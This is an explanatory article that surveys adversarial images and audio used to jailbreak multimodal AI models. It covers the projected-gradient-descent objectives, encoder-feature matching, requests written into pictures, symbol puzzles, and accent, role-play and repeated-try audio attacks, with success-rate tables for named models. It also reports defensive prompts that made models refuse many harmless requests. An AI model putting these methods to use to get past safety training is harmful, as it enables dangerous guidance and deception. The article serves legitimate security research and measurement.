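# How altered images and audio make AI models produce harmful or deceptive content

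## What is an adversarial input, and what does it act on?

An adversarial input is an image, recording or other input that someone has deliberately altered to make an AI model behave as they want. Research on such inputs began with image classifiers, which label photographs, so the worst outcome was a wrong label. Newer models can answer questions about a photo, act on spoken requests, animate a portrait, or read a text aloud in the voice from a short recording. An altered image or recording can therefore lead to dangerous guidance, or to footage and speech that deceive people about who did or said something.

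Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern computed from the classifier itself. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% (KDnuggets, *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks*, 2019). The change to each pixel was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The pattern looks like static, but they chose the sign of each change to push the classifier away from the right answer, and these small effects add up over the whole picture.

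Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", later argued for a wider meaning than the panda example suggests. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he preferred the definition from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which describes an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition doesn't require a small change. Goodfellow's phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material", counts because he looked for a setting that would make the model fail. The definition also doesn't require the input to succeed, which is useful because otherwise every attack would have a success rate of 100%.

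### The constrained problem

Most of the research does use small changes, though, and most of those attacks solve some version of one problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $F$ the model, and $\delta$ the perturbation, meaning the change that the attacker adds. The attacker picks a target output $y_{\text{target}}$ and a loss $L$, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to the target. In the form that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) give in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, the attacker then looks for

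$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the perturbation budget, ε, caps it. Other versions cap something else, such as the number of pixels that change. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what it learned to refuse. To find one, the attacker can replace the loss with the probability that the answer contains forbidden content and try to raise that probability. In a looser version with no target, the attacker only pushes the output away from the correct one. The panda attack had no target, so "gibbon" was not chosen in advance.

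Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255, because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 16/255, each value may change by up to 16 in either direction, which is about 6% of the full range and roughly sixteen times the budget in the panda example. A value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136, and a value of 5 anything from 0 to 21, since values can't go below 0. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in its own direction. The permitted pictures fill a box around the original, in a space with one dimension per value, and the attack searches the box for the point with the lowest loss.

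The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The gradient tells the attacker, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would reduce the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it once and spent the whole budget in a single jump. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the multi-step version, which for a targeted attack reads

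$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that helps the attack, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any value outside the box to its edge. The attacker then repeats the process from the new picture, starting with a new gradient. If each step were five levels, a pixel that started at 120 and kept rising would go to 125, 130 and 135. The next step would take it to 140, and the projection would return it to 136, the edge of the box. Another pixel might rise twice and then fall, because the best direction changes as the rest of the picture changes.

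A search that takes small steps can get stuck at a poor local optimum, so Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone won't do much better than this method, which has been a default since. They used handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the clustering is mainly evidence about small classifiers.

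Researchers originally limited changes to ε so that the altered image would keep the original's correct label, which spared them from paying people to relabel thousands of images. Goodfellow called this setup a toy game, good for basic research but a poor model of real security. A real attacker may paste, crop or repaint an image without staying within ε.

### Where the image or recording enters

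A vision-language model reads images and text and answers in text. Jain and colleagues divide it into three stages. An encoder turns the image into numerical features, a fusion step combines these with the features of the typed question, and a language model uses the result to write the answer. The altered image enters at the encoder, and any error it causes there passes to the later stages. Developers often reuse an encoder from an earlier project, where it learned from images alone, so the new model also has that encoder's weaknesses.

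An audio-language model takes in sound and text and answers in text or speech. Older voice assistants transcribed the speech and gave a language model the transcript. In current designs, the recording reaches the language model more directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Some models convert the sound into discrete tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, and add them to the word tokens. Others project continuous acoustic features into the numerical space where the model represents words, and a hybrid design does both. Rounding sound to the nearest token interrupts the gradient, so an attacker using projected gradient descent has to estimate it.

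An image-to-video generator turns a still image, usually with a text prompt, into a clip. Such generators typically pair a compressor with a diffusion transformer, a network that works on the compressed data, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In HunyuanVideo 1.5, the generator behind *FrameForge* (2026), the compressor shrinks a video by a factor of 16 in its spatial dimensions and 4 in time. The user's picture serves as the first frame. In *LTX-Video* (2025), the compressed picture goes in nearly free of noise while every other frame starts as pure noise, so the generator builds the rest of the clip around the picture. Wan2.1, whose design *Neural Computers* (2026) follows, passes the picture through both the compressor and a separate image encoder called CLIP, which extracts visual features, and a perturbation can target either one.

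Voice cloning means producing new speech in a person's voice from a recording of them. In the systems that Li, Shi and colleagues examine in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses...*, a speaker encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is speaking. A text-to-speech component then reads out any text in that voice. Because the embedding comes from the recording, altering the recording can change whose voice comes out. The formula above applies almost unchanged, since a digital recording is also a long list of numbers, and ε limits the change to each audio sample.

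### Safety training and refusal

After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, on example answers and on ratings of its answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. This learned tendency to decline, called refusal, makes harmful answers less likely but still possible, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, a hundred times each, with no tricks and an ordinary amount of randomness in the output. On a single try, the model refused all 50. After a hundred tries, their strictest procedure for this test counted half of the requests as successes, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. An adversarial input aimed at refusal therefore only needs to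 make a harmful answer more likely. The voice-cloning pipeline that Li and colleagues describe has no refusal to defeat, because nothing in it checks whether a text should be spoken.

### The user and the third party

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who controls the whole input and wants the output. For this reason, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks. The attacker has little need for stealth because nobody else has to look at the image, so the limit on δ is mostly a convention of the research.

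A third-party attacker is much more constrained. This attacker alters material that an innocent user then gives to the model, such as a meeting recording to transcribe or a song to identify. Chen and colleagues also describe a participant in an online meeting whose own microphone feeds the assistant, and software agents that fetch media from web pages with no person listening. If the altered material hides a command, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. It can work because a generative model takes in data and instructions through the same channel. NIST observes that the victim is often the user. The attacker can neither see nor change what the user asks, so one recording has to work across unpredictable questions. It also has to sound normal, which makes the perturbation budget a real constraint for this attacker.

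Instead of hiding a command, the third party may make the model describe a different scene from the one a person sees. This attack, known as semantic substitution, gives the user a false answer to an honest question and doesn't have to involve any safety rule.

### Perturbations, instructions and accents

The constrained problem covers only perturbations that an attacker computes by optimisation. Other adversarial inputs need no such computation. An attacker can write an instruction into a picture, or speak it in a recording, and rely on the model to treat it like a typed request. People can often see or hear such an instruction too. An attacker can also make an ordinary change to a harmful spoken request, such as changing its accent or language. Jain and colleagues cite work by Roh and co-authors in which multilingual and multi-accent variants substantially raised the success of audio jailbreaks.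 Removing faint noise from these inputs doesn't help, because a written instruction stays legible and an accent contains no hidden signal to remove.

There is much more evidence about images and video than about audio. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

Ordinary misuse involves no adversarial input. If someone uploads a politician's speech to a voice cloning service, types a false confession and downloads the result, the system has done what its makers built it to do. The same is true when a video generator animates a portrait according to a deceptive prompt. Such misuse may cause more harm than any optimised perturbation, but a fake clip in circulation is not by itself evidence that anyone attacked a model.

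### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradients used in projected gradient descent. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to those parameters. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data and architecture, and NIST says such a strong assumption is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the parameters and can at most send queries and read the replies, as is usual with a commercial service. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial access, for instance to the image encoder but not the language model behind it. Jain and colleagues counted 36 black-box studies, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 mixed. These labels may not be comparable across studies because, as Goodfellow complained, researchers use "black box" for quite different amounts of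 access.

Many black-box attacks depend on transfer, which means that an input built to fool one model also fools another. The attacker runs a white-box attack on an accessible model, called the surrogate, and submits the result to the real target. Goodfellow notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data is partly relying on luck. Training the surrogate to imitate the target's replies works better, as does attacking several surrogates at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that he reproduces, images were built to fool four classifiers together, and a fifth that was not used to build them classified at most 6% of them correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is a far easier goal than making a chatbot give a chosen answer. Models that anyone can download make convenient surrogates. Chen and colleagues point out that some companies publish models closely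 related to the systems they sell, so an attacker can examine the inside of a model very similar to a nominally black-box target.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt, what they count as a success and how they judge it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses under attack by the number of responses evaluated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is typically the fraction of harmful requests for which the attacker succeeded, however many tries that took. Their examples, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, are text jailbreaks, but the rate is calculated the same way for images and audio.

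Tries matter enormously. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the older one on a single response. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts would be enough to reach 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each of a set of unmodified requests from Llama 2-7B, with the randomness turned up, and reached 83%, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on the model.

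A person or a program then has to decide which answers count as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues scored a translation-based attack at 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, and at 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they checked the answers behind the higher figure for one target model, 31 of the 50 selected answers had only translated the request back into English. A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

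Models can also differ in how often they give violating answers before anyone attacks them, so the MLCommons benchmark pairs each success rate with a baseline for unmodified requests. Some requests labeled harmful are also harmless. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues inspected included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

The measured success of a voice attack can also depend on where in the system it is measured. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the encoder places the altered recording closest to the target speaker, and attacks using projected gradient descent met this criterion every time. In one of their systems, the altered recording scored 0.96 for similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, but the speech the system generated from it scored 0.31.

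## How can an altered image make a model give dangerous guidance?

An attacker can use an image to bypass a vision-language model's refusals in three main ways. The first is to optimise the pixels against the whole model so that a harmful answer becomes more likely. The second, which takes less computation, is to optimise them against the encoder alone, so that the language model receives the features of a different picture. The third needs no optimisation and involves putting the harmful part of a request in the picture as visible words or symbols.

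### Optimising for a harmful answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers, so its negative logarithm is a sum. If $t$ is the typed request and $y$ is a harmful text with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises

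$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta,\,t)\;=\;-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\,x+\delta,\,t\big).$$

If the model gives the first token of a compliant answer a 1% chance, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. If the attacker raises the chance to 90%, it adds only 0.1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Projected gradient descent then uses this gradient to adjust the pixels, within their allowed range, to make the harmful text more likely. A refusal becomes less likely at the same time, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

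An attacker only has to target the opening words of a harmful answer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that a model which starts with harmful text will continue without further help. They attacked three small open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, and made each produce their chosen toxic phrase in every attempt. They set no real limit on how much they could alter the images, but small changes were enough. LLaVA needed the smallest, with an average straight-line distance of 0.86 between the original and altered images, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others.

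Carlini and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, using text alone. The best text attack worked 8% of the time. To check whether this low rate reflected Vicuna's safety training or weak attacks, they ran the same attacks on test cases known to have a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of these, so the low rate on Vicuna was poor evidence of safety. The image attacks showed that inputs capable of producing the forbidden text did exist.

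The attack in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to producing dangerous guidance than attacks that only make a model swear. The researchers optimised an image, without any typed request, to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then paired the image with harmful requests not used in the optimisation. Their main target was a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. They wrote 40 requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers they judged harmful.

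| Image | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The increase for violence and crime is surprising, because the 66 sentences were insults, not instructions for crimes. Even the smallest budget raised the rate in this category by 30 points. Qi and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to a request for help with murdering a spouse. The model refused 70% of the time with an ordinary picture and complied 78% of the time with the altered one. They compare the image to a tuned prompt and say that a few examples of bad behaviour are enough to make the model harmful in general.

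MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of the violence and crime requests when given the unaltered image, so the alteration accounts for only part of the final figure. A larger perturbation budget didn't always make the attack more effective, as two of the four columns peak at 32/255.

Qi and colleagues then used two automatic classifiers to score the model's continuations of 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic replies. According to one classifier, Perspective API, the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34.8% to 53.6% at ε = 16/255 and to 67.2% at 64/255. The attack also worked on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had some of the strongest safety training of any open model at the time. The share for that model rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. However, these scores measure toxic language, and the share of outputs containing threats never rose above 7%.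 The human ratings are better evidence about guidance, but they cover only 40 requests.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, trained one image to make the same kind of LLaVA begin its answers to many different harmful requests by agreeing. They tested the image on 100 other requests and rated the answers by hand. The success rate was 4% with an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower, 8% with ε = 2/255, 76% with 4/255 and 92% with 8/255. A newer text attack than the ones Carlini and colleagues had tried reached 82% on the same task, fairly close to the best image result.

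With no limit on the perturbation, the rate fell to 64%. A looser limit can't remove any solutions, so the optimisation must have found images that achieved a lower loss but worked less well as attacks. This is possible because the loss rewards certain opening words rather than the answer an attacker wants after them. Bailey and colleagues looked at the failures and suggest that the image had overfitted, so the model produced the agreeing opening exactly as trained but then didn't answer the question.

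The same method gave Bailey and colleagues control over more than refusals. At ε = 8/255, an image made LLaVA output one exact sentence of their choice in 99% of cases, whatever the user had typed. Another image made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, even on related questions, such as which river runs beside the tower. This false belief was much harder to produce. Only 10% of answers fitted it at 16/255, and 85% did with no limit on the change to the image. A third party who wanted a user to receive wrong advice would need this kind of control with only small changes to the image. None of the fixed-sentence images worked on a model left out of the optimisation. An image trained on two models together worked on both (99.8% and 80.6%) but scored 0% on a third.

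### Attacking only the encoder

Running gradients through a whole vision-language model takes a lot of memory, and the attacker needs all of its parameters. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, avoided both problems by ignoring the language model. The features that the encoder $E$ computes from a picture mark a point in a feature space. The attacker picks a forbidden subject, computes its point $h_{\text{target}}$, and then changes a harmless-looking picture $x'$ to bring its own point as close as possible:

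$$\min_{x'}\;\big\|E(x')-h_{\text{target}}\big\|_2 .$$

The language model receives the features that an encoder computes from an image, not the pixels. If an altered landscape and a photograph of a weapon have the same features, the model gets the same input from both. The attacker then types a vague question about whatever the picture shows, and the model infers the subject from the features. The attacker optimizes the image to match those features rather than to produce a particular harmful answer, so one image works with many questions and one question with many images. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, which is often a public one such as CLIP.

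Shayegani and colleagues tried four kinds of target: the features of a harmful word from CLIP's text encoder, a picture of the written word, a picture of the object, and a picture containing both. They ran 6,400 queries on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, covering eight subjects that OpenAI's rules forbade. The three picture targets jailbroke the models significantly more often than the text-encoder target. This fits what Bailey and colleagues found when they could not bring an image's features close enough to those of a written prompt to affect a model's behaviour. CLIP learned to give matching pictures and captions similar features, but a gap remains between picture features and text features, and it is hard to alter an image enough to close it.

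Matching the features only conveys the subject to the language model, which can still refuse to discuss it. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) found in *FigStep* that moving a single harmful word into the image was not enough when the language model had strict safety training.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, August 2026) tested encoder-only attacks on four newer open models. For each of 1,000 random pairs of photographs, the attack altered the first to match the features of the second. A small language model then judged whether the tested model's description of the altered photograph fitted the second one. The tests included no harmful requests, so the results bear on feature matching and not on refusal.

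The attack's success rate varied widely between models. With a budget of 0.05 of the colour range, which lets each value move by about 13 levels out of 255, it succeeded on 41% of pairs for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. At 0.20, Qwen2.5-VL rose to 25% and Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2%, but that budget lets each value move by 51 levels, which people could probably see. When Zini and colleagues only wanted to change the description, no matter to what, they succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest budget.

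Geometry may explain the gap between these two results. In feature space, nearly every direction leads away from the original meaning, but only a small region means "ambulance", and the permitted pictures may not include one that reaches it. A jailbreak by feature matching must reach a specific region like this, which is harder than moving away from the original meaning. The random pairs made this even harder because most matched a starting picture with an unrelated target. An attacker could choose a starting picture closer to the target.

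Optimising an image through the encoder alone takes much less computation than using the full model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per image this way, while optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

### Putting the request in the picture

Gong and colleagues wrote the harmful request into the image as readable text and typed only a neutral instruction to respond to it. The attack needs no gradients, so anyone who can upload an image can use it. They had GPT-4 generate 500 harmful questions on ten topics, checked them by hand, and reported an average success rate of 82.5% on six open models from 2023.

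Even a blank image can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, gave six models 750 harmful typed instructions, first alone, then with a blank image, then with a photograph related to the request. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the instructions when given alone, 54% with the blank image and 68% with the photograph. The figures for Google's Gemini Pro Vision were 0%, 23% and 31%. OpenAI's GPT-4V was the exception, at 5%, 4% and 7%.

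Their attack, HADES, combines these effects. It moves the harmful keyword into the picture as readable text, adds a generated picture related to the request and, if the attacker has the model's parameters, adds an image optimised to make the model agree. On LLaVA-1.5, the first two parts together reached 78.5%, and the optimised image raised this to 90.3%. On a LLaVA with a better-trained language model, the optimised image made more difference, raising the rate from 64.9% to 82.5%. Without the optimised image, HADES reached 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% on GPT-4V.

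Moving the keyword out of the typed text and into the picture made the attack more effective on Gemini Pro Vision but less effective on LLaVA-1.5, which often misread the word and answered some harmless question instead. So far the attack has become less effective as models have improved at reading text in images, although the HADES study concluded that the reverse would happen. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, tried the picture-and-text pairs from the HADES dataset on newer models. The pairs succeeded 64.7% of the time on Qwen2-VL and 2.5% on its successor, Qwen3-VL. The drop from InternVL2 to InternVL3.5 was smaller, from 41.1% to 29.7%. The success rate was 6.9% on GPT-4.1 mini and 15.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models read text in images well, so the decline probably comes from better refusals.

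*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, May 2026) reran the older attacks on six recent models alongside four new attacks. The new attacks convey the harmful part of a request indirectly, through symbols, scenes, lettering or picture puzzles. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard set. The table shows two of the older attacks, the new attack that uses symbols, and a version of it in which the symbols and their key are plain text. Each figure is the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attempts produced a fully compliant answer.

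| Model | FigStep | HADES | Symbols in a picture | Same scheme in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 9.0 | 40.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 12.0 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 11.0 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 32.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 |

FigStep, then a two-and-a-half-year-old attack, still worked on nearly half of the requests to two of the six models. The symbol attack succeeded far more often on three of the six. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted it, and the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that resistance can vary widely among one company's models.

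Azulay and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that safety training on text doesn't carry over to images. The last two columns support this for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the picture version worked four times as often as the text version. For the other five models, the two versions worked about equally often. The picture puzzles are evidence against the claim, because their text equivalents succeeded more often on every model that received both. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how models handle disguised requests of any kind, including those that don't use images.

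Repeated attempts also inflate these numbers. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a single attempt with symbols succeeded 15.1% of the time, while at least one of five attempts succeeded 40.9% of the time. The five-attempt rate would have been 56% if attempts were independent and every request equally vulnerable. It was lower presumably because the model refuses some requests no matter how often the attacker asks.

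### From a missing refusal to useful guidance

A model that doesn't refuse may still be no use to a wrongdoer. It may misunderstand the request, agree but give no instructions, or give instructions that are vague or wrong. The success rates above are based on very different ways of counting these cases.

Carlini and colleagues used the loosest test, searching the output for a toxic word. In their text experiments, a reply in which Vicuna swore, said it was joking and offered polite assistance counted as toxic. Li and colleagues had a classifier label each answer as harmful or not. Bailey and colleagues asked whether the model had made a "reasonable" effort to do what the request asked. This test is stricter and depends more on the rater.

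Zhang and colleagues directly compared a loose test with a strict one. One of their attacks used text in the picture to push a model towards an agreeing reply. On Qwen3-VL, a classifier called Llama Guard 3 labelled 45% of the resulting answers harmful on one set of requests and 52% on another. The attack scored only 0.02 on both sets with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far an answer meaningfully satisfies the harmful request. In nearly all of the apparent successes, the model seems to have agreed to the request without meaningfully fulfilling it. The two measures were much closer for the HADES pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 16% and 0.19, so a loose test isn't always misleading. It is least reliable for attacks that optimise for agreement or ask for it directly.

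Azulay and colleagues had three AI models grade each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Only clear and actionable answers counted as successes, and ties went to the lower grade. The three graders agreed on 84% of answers. They most often disagreed about whether the tested model had misunderstood the task or fully complied with it, which suggests that even capable judges can find it hard to tell a useful answer from an irrelevant one.

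This is the strictest of the measures here, but it doesn't include an expert check of whether the instructions would work. The judges read the request and the answer, so a confidently written plan could earn the top grade even if it contained a mistake that would make it fail.

The value of a correct answer also depends on the request. In one successful example from Azulay and colleagues, GPT-5.2 decoded a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites and listed well-known programming libraries for reading web pages, which anyone can find in a beginner's tutorial. All three judges graded the answer as full compliance. HarmBench also contains much more dangerous requests, such as a plan for taking a bomb through airport security, and an average over the whole set counts both kinds equally.

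Early researchers acknowledged that their models gave little useful guidance. When an altered image made one model explain how to get away with murdering a neighbour, the first step it gave was to find out where the neighbour's house was. Carlini and colleagues called this "rather poor advice" and said that the toxic text they obtained was available anywhere on the internet. Qi and colleagues likewise wrote that their models' limited abilities limited the harm.

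A success rate doesn't measure how much an answer adds to what people could find with a search engine or in a library. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without the attacked model and have experts compare the results. An attacker who can compute gradients through a model already has its parameters and, as Gong and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training entirely. An optimised image therefore gives that attacker little new, though it is more useful if it also works on a model whose parameters the attacker can't reach. A request written into a picture doesn't require access to the parameters, so it is the more practical threat, even though developers have blocked some of its older forms.

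Models' limited ability is becoming less of a safeguard. Carlini and colleagues blamed the poor murder advice on the model's incompetence and expected a better model to give more usable answers. Azulay and colleagues similarly found that many of their attacks failed because the model misinterpreted the picture, not because it refused, so some of these attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

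## How can altered sound make a model misbehave?

The encoder of an audio-language model turns a recording, often 16,000 numbers per second, into the features or tokens that the language model uses to write its answer. An attacker can change the words spoken (the semantic layer), how they are spoken (the acoustic layer), the waveform (the signal layer) or the encoder's output (the embedding layer). These names come from *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

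A semantic attack might recast a harmful request as part of a story. An acoustic attack keeps the request but delivers it in another accent, emotion or language. Signal attacks usually keep the speaker's words and alter the waveform, either with ordinary processing such as echo and compression or with a perturbation optimised against the model. Embedding attacks start from the encoder's output. Feng and colleagues describe one by Ma and co-authors, who search for a sequence of audio tokens that gets past the model's refusals and then synthesise a sound from it.

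Anyone who can speak to a model can change the words or the voice, but optimising noise usually requires a white-box attack on the target model or a surrogate.

### Changing the words or the voice

Feng and colleagues gave ten open models 100 harmful requests only as synthetic speech. An AI judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained specific, usable harmful content. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also gave the models 100 harmless requests to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model should answer. The table gives average percentages for the models without a defence and with each of two defences.

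| Input | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Text-style jailbreak, spoken | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Request framed as role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Any of 20 edited recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Any of 20 spoken versions | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

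The highest figure, 45.8%, comes from trying many versions of a request and counting the request as a success if any version worked. Each version combined a language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking speed, and the first was always the plain request. This is a form of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which Hughes and co-authors vary a request at random until one version works. The models always chose the most likely next token, so playing the same recording again should have given the same answer. The rise from 7.1% to 45.8% must therefore come from the changes to the recording.

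The 45.8% success rate over 20 tries doesn't show that an unusual voice makes a refusal less likely. If every version had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 3% would give that rate of at least one success. An average version may therefore be no more effective than the plain request, and the attacker may gain from repeated tries because a model that refuses one recording may accept the next. The test also changed the language as well as the voice, since about 86% of the versions were machine translations into nine other languages.

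Repeated sampling is also slow. Preparing and testing 20 spoken versions of a request took about 75 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 12 seconds for role-play, which needed only one attempt.

The success rates behind these averages varied widely between models. Role-play succeeded on 86% of requests to Voxtral-Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, but on 5% of requests to Audio Flamingo 3. Editing the recording worked on 62% of requests to Audio Flamingo 3 and 1% of requests to Qwen3-Omni.

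The guard model in these tests was VoiceShield, a classifier that checks a recording before the main model receives it. It stopped nearly all of the spoken text-style jailbreaks but made almost no difference to the attack with 20 spoken versions. The defensive prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, cut that attack's success rate to 9.8%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. One model, MOSS-Audio-4B, refused 56% of harmless requests with no defence, so its low attack success rates are partly due to how often it refuses requests of any kind.

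### Speech compared with text

Feng and colleagues tested only speech, so their results can't show whether a spoken request is more likely to succeed than a typed one. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *JALMBench*. They collected 246 harmful requests, produced typed and spoken versions, and applied eight kinds of attack to 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The resulting 245,355 recordings last more than 1,000 hours. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

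With no attack, the models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of spoken requests and 17.0% of typed ones. The gap is small on average but very large for some models. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, while the figures for Qwen2-Audio were 6.9% and 7.3%. Two older models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, complied more often with typed requests, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor performance on audio.

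The most successful attack, with a success rate of 96.2%, was a version of AdvWave in which GPT-4o rewords the request for up to 30 rounds. A different version of AdvWave optimises the waveform. The next best attack, at 90.4%, also reworded the request, and it was counted as a success if any of 40 persuasive versions worked. An attack that split the request between typed text and sound reached 88.9%. Attacks that edited the recording were less successful, at 54.2% with up to 600 random variations and 45.4% with 18 fixed ones. Rewording also beat editing in tests by Feng and colleagues, even though they allowed 20 edited recordings and only one role-play version.

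Text jailbreaks can be less effective when converted to speech. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them as speech and found an average success rate of 9.1% on models that process sound directly, compared with 42.7% for text. Many of the spoken prompts were too long, since some encoders accept only 30 seconds of audio. Peng and colleagues had the same problem with an attack that gives the model several examples of harmful answers, because its longest version averaged 330 seconds of speech.

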